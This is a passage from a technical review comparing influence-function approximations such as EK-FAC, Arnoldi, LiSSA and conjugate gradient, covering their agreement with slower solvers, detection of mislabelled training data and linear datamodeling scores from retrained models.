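Each of these records is far smaller than a 28-gigabyte gradient but larger than Arnoldi's 400 bytes, and the records for a whole dataset still take up substantial space. For the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, Li and colleagues needed 1,639 gibibytes (GiB) with LoGra and 81 GiB with LoRIF at the same projection size. With 64 times as many projection dimensions, LoRIF needed 647 GiB.

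Building any of these indexes also requires computing a gradient once for every training example. To reduce this computation, Li and colleagues shortened the training sequences and, for their larger models, indexed only fine-tuning data. Indexing a whole pretraining corpus would still require computing gradients for all of it before the first query.

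## Agreement with slower and more exact calculations

The errors in EK-FAC and Arnoldi influence scores depend on the trained network's gradients and curvature, so researchers measure them by experiment. They choose a few queries and a few hundred training examples, compute each example's influence on each query with a slower method that makes fewer approximations, and check how closely EK-FAC or Arnoldi reproduces the scores. They usually measure agreement with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, or Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks.

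A perfect correlation between the fast and slow methods' scores would mean that the fast method inverts the matrix as accurately as the slow one, but it would not show whether the scores predict the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues divided the gap between influence scores and retraining results into five parts, and the error from solving the linear system was the smallest.

A rank correlation also gives little weight to the few examples that researchers most want to find. If a method ranked 500 candidates perfectly but put the five most influential at the bottom, its rank correlation would still be 0.94.

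### EK-FAC and Arnoldi against conjugate gradient

Bao and colleagues compared both methods with the same slow solver, conjugate gradient, and took its scores as the reference. They trained a small GPT-NeoX transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and analysed its 1.18 million MLP weights and 0.39 million attention weights. They picked ten test passages at random as queries and paired each with 500 training passages.

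The correlations below are averages over the ten queries, with the standard deviation across queries. The time per query covers all 500 candidates.

| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Setup time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Reference | None | 914 s |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 ± 0.089 | 1.17 h | 3.6 s |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 ± 0.092 | 1.14 h | 2.6 s |
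| LiSSA | 0.518 ± 0.092 | None | 4,514 s |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 ± 0.074 | None | 5.8 s |
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.184 ± 0.049 | None | 6.4 s |
| Arnoldi | 0.071 ± 0.092 | 3.35 h | 235 s |
| TRAK | 0.013 ± 0.036 | 18.6 h | 0.05 s |

Centred kernel alignment is a similarity measure designed for a network's internal representations, which Bao and colleagues applied to gradients instead.

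EK-FAC agreed best with the reference, and Arnoldi did worse than the gradient dot product, which ignores curvature. The gap between EK-FAC and Arnoldi is about six times the standard deviation, so the choice of queries is unlikely to explain it. EK-FAC's lead over LiSSA is much less certain. Their Pearson correlations are almost equal, at 0.646 for EK-FAC and 0.632 for LiSSA, while Arnoldi's is 0.043.

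TRAK's low score is hard to interpret because TRAK estimates a different quantity from the reference. Bao and colleagues averaged TRAK over ten models, each trained on a random half of the data, whereas the reference describes a single model trained on all the data.

The row for MLP weights also weakens Bao and colleagues' conclusion that attention weights, which make up 25 per cent of the parameters, contribute only 14.5 per cent of the influence. That 14.5 per cent matches the relative fall in correlation, from 0.612 to 0.523, when EK-FAC leaves out the attention weights, but a fall in correlation does not measure a share of influence. If the two groups of weights contribute independently, the share of the variance depends on the square of the correlation, and the same numbers give attention about 27 per cent, close to its share of the parameters.

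### How accurate the reference was

LiSSA and conjugate gradient were solving the same equation, with the same matrix and damping. If both had converged, their scores would have agreed almost perfectly. The scores had a correlation of 0.518, so at least one method was far from the solution.

LiSSA almost certainly was. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives what happens when LiSSA stops after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$. Its weight on a direction with curvature $\lambda_j$ is

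$$\frac{1-\big(1-\alpha(\lambda_j+\delta)\big)^J}{\lambda_j+\delta}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\lambda_j+\delta+\frac{1}{\alpha J}},$$

so stopping early acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. Bao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001 and used a step size of 0.001 for up to 10,000 steps. The extra damping was therefore at least 0.1, a thousand times the intended amount. In a direction with no curvature, the correct weight is 10,000, and LiSSA reached about 10. Klochkov and Liu note that users have little guidance on how to set LiSSA's step size and number of steps.

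The accuracy of conjugate gradient is less clear. Bao and colleagues tried several run lengths, up to 2,000 iterations, but do not specify which one supplied the reference. The run times suggest it was the longest. Each iteration of conjugate gradient or LiSSA needs one product with $G$, so iterations of the two methods should take about the same time. LiSSA took 4,514 seconds for 10,000 steps, or 0.45 seconds each. Conjugate gradient took 914 seconds, which is 0.46 seconds per iteration if it ran for 2,000 iterations.

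This also suggests that the solver ran out of iterations before it converged. The algorithm, as described, stops once the residual is small enough. The residual is the difference between the query gradient and $(G+\delta I)$ times the current solution, and is zero for an exact answer. A run that used all 2,000 iterations probably never met this stopping condition, though the paper doesn't report the final residual.

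A standard bound shows why 2,000 iterations might not be enough. Let $\kappa=(\lambda_{\max}+\delta)/\delta$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest damped eigenvalue. After $n$ iterations, measuring the error in the norm defined by the damped matrix,

$$\frac{\text{remaining error}}{\text{initial error}}\;\le\;2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^{n}.$$

With $\delta=0.0001$ and a largest eigenvalue of 100, the bound guarantees that at most 4 per cent of the error remains after 2,000 iterations. With a largest eigenvalue of 1,000, about the most that their LiSSA step size could safely handle, the limit rises to 56 per cent. Conjugate gradient often does much better than this bound, but the bound assumes that the matrix stays the same throughout.

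Conjugate gradient may not have converged here. Bao and colleagues estimated $G$ from batches of 32 passages to make the computation feasible. Conjugate gradient chooses each search direction so that it doesn't undo progress along earlier ones, but that guarantee fails if the matrix changes between steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives this problem with random batches as the reason researchers usually prefer LiSSA for influence functions.

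A slow solver can be less accurate than a fast approximation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), a paper on nested optimisation problems, tested this on linear regression with random data, where the exact inverse is available. Conjugate gradient and a truncated version of the series behind LiSSA were accurate for small problems. With a fixed number of iterations, however, their errors grew rapidly as the number of parameters increased, while K-FAC's stayed orders of magnitude lower. K-FAC is exact for this linear model, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be in a transformer.

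EK-FAC's score of 0.612 therefore measures its agreement with an imperfect calculation, and its agreement with the true solution could be higher or lower. Arnoldi's score has the same uncertainty. An inaccurate reference would not obviously favour EK-FAC, though, because conjugate gradient tends to resolve the steep directions first, which are the ones Arnoldi keeps.

### What Arnoldi's score measures

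A reference built on $G$ would normally favour EK-FAC, because EK-FAC approximates $G$, while Schioppa and colleagues designed Arnoldi influence for the full Hessian $H$. Bao and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this bias by running Arnoldi on $G$ as well, which also avoided negative eigenvalues. But the experiment therefore does not test Arnoldi influence in its original form, or show how EK-FAC would compare with a reference built on $H$.

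The damping matters more. With damping of 0.0001, very flat directions can be multiplied by up to 10,000, and Arnoldi drops all of them. Bao and colleagues ran 200 iterations and kept 20 eigenvectors for a model with about 1.6 million analysed weights. Adding 0.0001 to the 20 largest eigenvalues would hardly have changed Arnoldi's scores, but the reference scores depended heavily on how small the damping was.

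A rough model shows how low a score to expect from such a short list of directions. Suppose that $m$ directions contribute independently and equally to the reference scores, and that Arnoldi recovers $k$ of them exactly. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

With $k=20$ directions kept, a correlation of 0.071 corresponds to about 4,000 equally important directions in total. Matching EK-FAC's 0.612 would require keeping about 1,500 of them, which would take 9 gigabytes of storage for this small model and 42 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

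These figures are only illustrative. The standard error of Arnoldi's average is about 0.03, so the same calculation could give anywhere from roughly a thousand directions to more than a hundred thousand. The calculation also leaves out errors in the reference and in the Arnoldi basis. Still, truncation alone could explain a score this low. The experiment does not show how quickly the score would improve with more directions.

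Noise in the basis may have contributed. Schioppa and colleagues computed each matrix-vector product on 512 examples in their main experiments, while Bao and colleagues used batches of 32. If the batch changed at each iteration, so did the matrix whose eigenvectors the procedure was estimating.

The implementation also seems to have been unusual. Bao and colleagues wrote their own Arnoldi code, and its setup took about 60 seconds per iteration. In the same experiment, LiSSA and conjugate gradient computed a product with $G$ in less than half a second. Keeping the basis perpendicular takes little arithmetic for a model of this size, so it can't explain why an iteration took over a hundred times as long. Each iteration may have averaged many batches, which would make noise a less likely cause of the poor result, or the code may have been slow.

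### Run times depend on the implementation

Based on the reported timings, EK-FAC is the better choice unless there are only a few queries. Including setup, it takes less time than conjugate gradient by the fifth query, and less than LiSSA even for one. Arnoldi needs 18 queries to overtake conjugate gradient. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which proposes an alternative that avoids inverting the Hessian, also concludes that EK-FAC is most efficient when many queries or training examples share the setup.

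The difference in time per query is less certain. Bao and colleagues write that Arnoldi took about 120 times as long as EK-FAC, but their table lists 235 seconds for Arnoldi and 3.6 seconds for EK-FAC, a factor of 66.

Even that factor probably exaggerates the difference between the algorithms. The gradient dot product took 5.8 seconds per query, including the gradients of all 500 candidates. Once the program has a gradient, finding its components along 20 stored directions takes only about 31 million multiplications, so Arnoldi could have scored the candidates in little more than 6 seconds. The 235 seconds it took may be due to forward-mode differentiation, which would require about 10,000 separate passes if the program handled one example and one direction at a time. This model was small enough not to need it.

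It is also unclear why EK-FAC was faster than the gradient dot product, since it has to compute the same kinds of gradients and then solve for the query. Its setup used 320,000 passages (10,000 batches of 32), 64 times the default number of examples in *Concept Influence*. A smaller sample might have given similar factors in far less time.

*dattri-LLM* (2026) introduces a software library for attribution in large language models and compares its version of EK-FAC with that of another library, Bergson, using the same 64 queries, hardware budget and damping rule. On the two smaller models, Bergson took about ten times as long, and the two versions were almost equally accurate. On OLMo-3-7B, Bergson ran out of GPU memory, while the new library finished. Reducing each Kronecker factor to 64 dimensions made the new library's version 27 times faster on that model, but less accurate.

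The speedup can depend just as much on the task. Arnoldi was 19 times faster per query than LiSSA in Bao and colleagues' experiment, while Schioppa and colleagues reported a speedup of three to four orders of magnitude for self-influence. Bao and colleagues needed only one LiSSA solution for each set of 500 candidates, whereas self-influence needs one per example.

### EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues measured the PBRF directly to avoid relying on a linear solver that had not converged. For each training example, they fine-tuned the model under the PBRF's penalties with the Adam optimiser and used the resulting change in the query's loss as the reference value.

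The small experiments covered two regression datasets, Concrete and Energy, and three image datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a convolutional network, ResNet-20, for CIFAR-10 and networks with two hidden layers for the rest. For each dataset, they picked ten test examples at random as queries. For each query, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss and computed the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the PBRF. They then averaged the ten correlations. They ran LiSSA for as many steps as the dataset had examples and tuned its step size to prevent divergence.

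They then applied the same test to a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries. These included a sentence about how inflation is measured and an AI assistant's reply to being told that it would be shut down. At that size they could only approximate the PBRF, using many Adam steps, and they acknowledge that they could not be confident of solving the optimisation problem accurately.

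On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did, and EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA. EK-FAC was also at least ten times faster than LiSSA at processing ten queries, even counting the time to fit its factors.

Agreement with this reference is better evidence for EK-FAC than agreement with conjugate gradient. The reference allows the network to respond nonlinearly to the extra example, and on the small tasks the researchers could optimise it to convergence. EK-FAC's assumptions about independent layers and Kronecker factors did little visible harm to its accuracy compared with LiSSA, which does not make them. But on the language model the reference was only approximate, and the sample was small, at five queries.

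Agreement with LiSSA is also weaker evidence of EK-FAC's accuracy if LiSSA stopped too early. Both methods could then have missed some of the influence in flat directions, EK-FAC because its eigenvectors are approximate and LiSSA because stopping early adds damping. This shared failure would lower the correlation with the PBRF below 1, but errors from the linear approximation and the optimisation would lower it too, so the correlation alone could not separate them.

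Grosse and colleagues did not test Arnoldi. They mention it in one sentence on related work, as an earlier attempt to make influence functions faster. When discussing how to search a database of stored gradients, they say that projecting gradients into a small number of dimensions might not work well, because they expect multiplication by the damped inverse to make most directions in parameter space roughly equally important. Arnoldi can be expected to lose most of an influence score for the same reason.

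The PBRF would not be a neutral reference for the original form of Arnoldi, because a low correlation could come from the difference between $G$ and $H$ as well as from the missing directions.

### Other comparisons and better references

No other published study appears to have compared EK-FAC and Arnoldi with the same solver, so the direct evidence comes from one small model, ten queries and one setting of $k$. Hong and colleagues rank $H$, $G$, the block-diagonal version of $G$, EK-FAC and K-FAC by how much each approximation discards, but they do not include Arnoldi. *dattri* (2024), which introduces another attribution library, rates Arnoldi, conjugate gradient, LiSSA and explicit inversion of the Hessian by how far each outperforms random scores, not by how closely it matches an exact solution.

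*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares its own method with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, an image classifier. For the same query images, the two methods ranked similar or identical training images as the most influential. Because the methods work so differently, this agreement makes it less likely that the top results are artefacts of the Kronecker approximation. But the evidence is a set of example images, and neither method is an exact reference for the other.

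A more accurate reference is now practical for small models. ASTRA, the algorithm from *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, uses the EK-FAC approximation $\hat G$ to correct each step of an iterative solver:

$$u_{j+1}=u_j-\alpha\,(\hat G+\tilde\delta I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G+\delta I)\,u_j-\nabla L(q)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the current error in the equation, estimated on a fresh batch, and $\tilde\delta$ is the damping used in the correction. Multiplying by the EK-FAC inverse enlarges the steps in flat directions, where LiSSA makes slow progress. If $u_0=0$, $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\delta=\delta$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps reduce the error that EK-FAC leaves.

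In experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Concrete, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. A step size of 0.01 worked for all four, while the best step size for LiSSA varied between 0.01 and 1. The paper compares ASTRA with EK-FAC but not with Arnoldi. Comparing Arnoldi with the same solutions, while raising the number of directions $k$ from 20 into the thousands, would show how many it needs to match EK-FAC.

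## Detecting corrupted training examples

Arnoldi influence agreed poorly with conjugate gradient, but Schioppa and colleagues had judged it by whether it could find training examples they had deliberately corrupted. Researchers can check the results of this test because they know which labels they changed, even though they don't know the true influence of every example in a large dataset.

Koh and Liang used this test in 2017 on a spam classifier. They flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training emails and ranked all the emails by self-influence, which is each email's influence on its own loss. They simulated a person checking the emails in that order and correcting any wrong labels. Using this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking the highest-loss emails first or checking at random.

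*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) explains why the method should work. A mislabelled example is an outlier, so it has a strong effect, and training on it lowers the loss on its own wrong label. The loss on a correctly labelled example depends less on training on that example, because training on similar examples also lowers it.

Schioppa and colleagues measured success with two scores, both given here from 0 to 100. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Average precision is an average over the corrupted examples, where each one contributes the percentage of examples that are corrupted among itself and everything ranked above it.

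Suppose two of ten examples are corrupted and they rank first and fourth. The corrupted example ranks higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a corrupted and a clean example, so the AUC is 87.5. The precision is 100 per cent at the first corrupted example and 50 per cent at the second, so the average precision is 75. A random ranking has an AUC of about 50 and an average precision close to the percentage of examples that are corrupted. Average precision is the stricter measure when corrupted examples are rare, because a few clean examples near the top reduce it sharply.

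### Handwritten digits

For the first experiments, Schioppa and colleagues took a tenth of the MNIST digit images and mislabelled 20 per cent of them before training. They trained the regularised network with 3,000 parameters for 500,000 steps. Arnoldi found the wrong labels better than random projection did. It improved steadily as $k$ increased and eventually beat the exact Hessian.

An approximation can beat the exact calculation because the test measures how well a method finds wrong labels, not how accurately it estimates influence. The near-zero eigenvalues that Schioppa and colleagues blame can give a clean image the highest score. For example, if the Hessian has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.005, a mislabelled image with gradient $(5,\,0.1)$ has an exact self-influence of 4.5, while a clean image with gradient $(0.5,\,0.2)$ has 8.0. The clean image ranks first because of its small component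 along the flat direction, where the eigenvalue is 0.005. With only the steep direction, the scores are 2.5 for the mislabelled image and 0.025 for the clean one, so the mislabelled image ranks first.

*DataInf* (2023) proposes a faster approximation of influence for fine-tuned models. On four datasets, this approximation detected mislabelled data at least as well as exact influence did. *DataInf* suggests this may be because exact influence is not designed for that task.

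The network with 800,000 parameters was trained in a more ordinary way, with ten passes over the data and no regularisation. The comparison for this network included TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products at several checkpoints saved during training. If only the final checkpoint is used, TracIn is the same as the gradient dot product.

| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 99.7 | 98.7 |
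| LiSSA, ten steps | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint | 98.7 | 94.0 |
| Random projection, 100 directions | 98.6 | 93.9 |
| Arnoldi, $k=100$ | 98.2 | 92.9 |
| Random projection, 10 directions | 97.2 | 87.7 |
| Arnoldi, $k=10$ | 95.0 | 84.0 |
| Gradient of 100 random parameters | 91.8 | 72.6 |

Random projection beat Arnoldi at both sizes, although it ignores curvature. The dot product of an example's gradient with itself is the gradient's squared length, which random projection estimates with a typical error of about 45 per cent for 10 directions and 14 per cent for 100. With 100 directions it did almost as well as the full gradient. The length of the gradient was therefore nearly enough to identify the wrong labels, and even the gradient of 100 of the 800,000 parameters gave an AUC above 90.

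When Schioppa and colleagues trained the same network for 100 passes without regularisation, it overfitted, and Arnoldi's average precision with $k=100$ fell from 92.9 to 42.3. LiSSA and random projection both fell to 43.6. A network that has memorised a wrong label predicts it confidently, so the gradient on that example shrinks towards zero and can no longer be used to detect the error. TracIn with ten checkpoints kept an average precision of 72.1, presumably because the earlier checkpoints were saved before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

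### Translation

The Arnoldi method's best result came from a German-to-English translation model. Schioppa and colleagues trained a standard Transformer on the 6 million sentence pairs of WMT17, then sampled 4,096 pairs and shuffled the English sides of 256 of them. They made five such sets and averaged the results. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 6%.

| Method, using all layers | AUC | Average precision |
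|---|---|---|
| Arnoldi, $k=20$ | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Arnoldi, $k=10$ | 92.0 | 47.8 |
| Random projection, 20 directions | 85.2 | 28.0 |
| Random projection, 10 directions | 85.6 | 31.3 |
| Gradient of 100 random parameters | 79.3 | 19.7 |

Arnoldi's lead is far too large to be noise, so its directions carried information that the random ones did not. But the experiment does not show whether dividing by the eigenvalues helped, because Schioppa and colleagues did not test the same directions with equal weights. They also did not report results for the full gradient dot product, so Arnoldi is compared with a noisy estimate of it. When they used only the last three decoder layers, Arnoldi's lead at $k=20$ shrank to 2.7 (28.5 against 25.8).

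The model had been trained on the correctly paired sentences, not the shuffled pairs, so removing the shuffled pairs could not have had any effect. Their self-influence estimates how much the model would change if it learned them. This is a reasonable way to look for outliers, but it does not test attribution.

#### Filtering a web corpus

Schioppa and colleagues then tried the method on Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web, many of them mistranslated or in the wrong languages. They scored every pair with a model trained on WMT17, kept the pairs with the lowest self-influence and trained new translation models on them. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

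| Share of Paracrawl kept | Random projection | Arnoldi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8.7 BLEU | 19.6 BLEU |
| 5 per cent | 27.9 BLEU | 30.3 BLEU |
| 10 per cent | 28.6 BLEU | 30.8 BLEU |

Training on the full corpus gave 17.8 BLEU, and simple filtering rules that kept 14 per cent of the pairs gave 22.6. Training on the 10 per cent of pairs that Arnoldi ranked cleanest improved the score by 13.0 points over no filtering, but random projection, which does not use curvature, gained 10.8 of those points.

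The results for 1 per cent were poor because very short pairs, such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland", had the lowest self-influence. Low self-influence can mean that an example is easy rather than useful. Arnoldi also helped on data that other methods had already cleaned, raising the score from 36.3 to 37.4 when applied to the data selected by the winning entry in a 2018 filtering competition.

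*Make Every Example Count* repeated the Paracrawl experiment with a different test set and got 30.5 BLEU with Arnoldi filtering, compared with 21.4 without filtering. Filtering with single-checkpoint TracIn, computed on only some layers, gave 27.9. But on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers, removing the 10% of examples with the highest self-influence slightly reduced accuracy.

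The same paper compared artificial errors with real ones. It shuffled the answers of 10 per cent of the Natural Questions examples, and 94 per cent of these ranked in the top 30 per cent by self-influence. Only 29 per cent ranked in the top 20 per cent, which is not much better than chance. Human experts had separately checked 205 of the original examples, and none of those with wrong answers ranked in the top 20 per cent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that success with shuffled answers may not carry over to the mistakes people make.

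### A vision Transformer

The largest model in these tests was a vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Schioppa and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of the test images, which the model had not been trained on, and compared Arnoldi with random projection using the top 10 per cent, the top 20 per cent and all of the model's parameters.

Random projection led in four of the six comparisons and Arnoldi in the other two, both with $k=10$ and part of the network, although Schioppa and colleagues describe Arnoldi as the winner by a small margin. With all the parameters and 20 directions, random projection's average precision was 59.2 against 57.4 for Arnoldi, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 between runs. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that accounting for curvature may be unnecessary for this model and benchmark.

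### EK-FAC and LiSSA on mislabelled images

There is much less evidence of this kind for EK-FAC. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi discuss both EK-FAC and LiSSA and run a mislabelling test on image classifiers. They changed 10 per cent of the training labels, retrained the model, and measured how many of the wrong labels a person would find by checking the 10 to 50 per cent of images with the highest self-influence. They present the result as evidence for influence functions in general and do not say whether EK-FAC or LiSSA found more of the errors.

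They also ranked the original MNIST images, without adding any errors, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Some images labelled 3, for example, looked more like an 8. This is encouraging because the errors were natural, but they didn't compare the ranking with another method's, so the result doesn't show that the inverse Hessian was needed to find them.

Their case for EK-FAC over LiSSA is theoretical. LiSSA's error depends on how many steps it runs, while EK-FAC's depends on how accurate its fitted eigenvalues are, and they conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller for large models. However, their derivation assumes that EK-FAC uses the true eigenvectors of $G$, but in a real network it has only approximate ones.

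The study does not include Arnoldi, and the benchmark in *dattri* includes Arnoldi but not EK-FAC. No published study appears to have run both methods on the same corrupted data, so published results on this test do not show which is better.

Even a direct comparison might not show a difference between EK-FAC and Arnoldi. *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10 per cent of the labels in sets of 1,000 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found similar AUCs for all the attribution methods it tested.

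### Why many different matrices pass the test

Let $g$ be an example's gradient, $u$ the same vector scaled to length 1, and $B$ whatever matrix a method uses in place of the inverse Hessian. Self-influence is then

$$I(z,z)=g^\top Bg=\|g\|^2\,\big(u^\top Bu\big).$$

Only the second factor depends on the method. The first is the squared length of the gradient, which tends to be large for any example the model gets badly wrong. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The gradient with respect to its outputs is 99 times longer if the recorded label is wrong than if it is right, so its squared length is about 9,800 times larger. If the rest of the network scales both gradients similarly during backpropagation, $B$ would have to give the clean example's direction about 9,800 times more weight to reverse their order.

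*dattri* gives the extreme case of dividing the gradient dot product by the lengths of both gradients. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for every example compared with itself. Self-influence under this method therefore cannot identify mislabelled examples, though the method may work well for comparing different examples.

The AUC and average precision are also insensitive to most of the ranking. Both are 100 if every corrupted example comes first, however badly the method orders the clean ones. Correlation with a slow solver does depend on how the method orders ordinary examples for a particular query.

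A method can pass one test and fail the other, even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the model's Hessian has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 along the two axes. One mislabelled example has the gradient $(10,\,10)$, two clean examples have the gradients $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$, and a separate query has the gradient $(1,\,1)$.

| Example | Self-influence, exact | Self-influence, Arnoldi with $k=1$ | Influence on the query, exact | Influence on the query, Arnoldi with $k=1$ |
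|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 1,010 | 10 | 101 | 1 |
| First clean example | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second clean example | 10 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Both methods find the mislabelled example, but Arnoldi reverses the order of the clean ones. The same could happen in a large network. The few steep directions Arnoldi keeps may be enough to detect an unusually long gradient but omit most of what determines influence on a given query. This would explain why Arnoldi can find corrupted data well but agree poorly with conjugate gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* similarly attributes the success of random projection to the difference between detecting corrupted examples and estimating the effect of removing an example.

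The stability of the scores fits this explanation. *Make Every Example Count* trained the same question-answering model twice with different random seeds and batch sizes, and the two Arnoldi self-influence rankings had a correlation of 0.80. Earlier work had found correlations below 0.07 between training runs for influence between different examples. Self-influence can still be unstable on small datasets. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) trained on only 150 or 500 images, and the share of mislabelled images that self-influence found varied widely across 50 sampled versions of the model.

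Detection does not require a trained model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed scores on randomly initialised networks, and both influence functions and TracIn found flipped labels better than chance. In *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), influence functions scored very highly at detecting poisoned labels on MNIST but performed at chance level at selecting examples from the query's class.

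A harder version of the test ranks training examples by their harm to other examples instead of by self-influence. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 20 per cent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then ranked the images by how much they seemed to worsen predictions on 5,000 separate images with verified labels. A large gradient alone does not give an image a high rank, because the gradient must also point in a direction that harms predictions on the verified images.

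LiSSA scored 53.5 and gradient similarity 40.1 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision. Curvature therefore seems to have helped more here than in most of the self-influence tests. But when Li, Zhao and colleagues measured harm by the model's raw score for the correct class instead of its loss, LiSSA fell to 42.1 and TracIn rose from 34.9 to 60.2, so the choice of what to measure mattered as much as the choice of method. The researchers did not test EK-FAC or Arnoldi.

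## Comparison with retrained models

An influence method can find mislabelled examples without accurately estimating how removing them would change the model. To test those estimates directly, researchers leave out part of the training data, retrain the model, and check whether its behaviour changes as the influence scores predicted.

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example. Most recent studies instead leave out half the data at a time. They draw perhaps 100 random subsets, each containing half the training examples, and train new models on each subset. To predict how well a model trained on subset $S$ will do on query $q$, they add up the scores of the examples it contains:

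$$\hat f(S,q)=\sum_{z\in S}I(z,q).$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, is the Spearman rank correlation, across training subsets, between each subset's summed influence scores and the result on a query of the model retrained on that subset. Researchers average this correlation over many queries. A perfect ranking of the subsets scores 1, and random influence scores average about 0.

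### A small LDS example

Suppose a method gives four training examples, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, influence scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1 on a query. There are six ways to choose half of them.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Query loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ | 7 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| $a,c$ | 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| $a,d$ | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| $b,c$ | 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 5 |
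| $b,d$ | 1 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| $c,d$ | 0 | 6 | 2.0 | 6 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

$$\text{LDS}=1-\frac{6\times4}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx0.89.$$

Both swaps occur because models trained with $d$ did better than models trained with $c$ in its place, although $c$ has the higher score.

LDS does not depend on the size of the predictions. Multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.89. Adding ten to every score would also leave it unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size. A method could therefore have a high LDS and still be wrong about whether a given example helps or harms.

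However, one bad score can lower the LDS sharply. If the method gave $d$ a score of 50, every subset containing $d$ would move to the top and the LDS would fall to 0.20, even with $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the right order. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns about such outliers and notes that tests that remove only the highest-scoring examples are less affected by them.

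### Why random seeds swamp a single example

Two training runs on identical data produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the batches. Hong and colleagues cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), who show that this randomness accounts for much of the error in leave-one-out tests of influence functions.

Suppose removing one example raises the loss on a query by 0.001, while changing the random seed typically shifts it by 0.05. If researchers average $R$ runs with the example and $R$ runs without it, the difference between the averages has an error of about $0.05\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing that error to 0.0005, half the effect, would take 20,000 runs of each kind.

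Leaving out half the data gives a much larger signal. If each of 1,000 examples has an effect of about ±0.001, the totals for random halves typically vary by about 0.016. Averaging 50 seeds per subset reduces the seed noise to 0.007, which is small enough for a useful ranking. With 100 subsets, one LDS measurement takes 5,000 training runs.

### Adding the approximations one at a time

Hong and colleagues did this amount of retraining for each of their settings. They wanted to know whether a better approximation to the Hessian gives better influence scores, and which of the simplifications behind K-FAC does the most harm. They could compute the exact Hessian because their networks were small. Each was a multilayer perceptron trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels.

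They compared five matrices: the Hessian $H$, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, $G$ with the links between layers removed, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For each matrix $\hat H$, they measured the LDS and an approximation error,

$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v-v\|^2}{\|v\|^2},$$

averaged over training gradients $v$. The error is zero if $\hat H^{-1}$ undoes multiplication by $H$.

The LDS was generally lower for matrices that lose more information. The Hessian did best, with $G$ about equal or slightly behind, followed by block-diagonal $G$, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table divides the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps. In each cell, the first number is the step's percentage of the added error and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS. These networks had 16 units per layer.

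| Network | $H$ to $G$ | $G$ to block-diagonal $G$ | Block-diagonal $G$ to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, 10 passes over the data | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| Depth 8, 100 passes | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| Depth 8, 1,000 passes | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| Depth 4, 100 passes | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| Depth 1, 100 passes | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |

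The study's text describes some of the LDS figures as percentage points, but the figures in each setting add up to 100, so they are shares of the total loss. The total loss shrank with training, and by 1,000 passes the five methods were close together.

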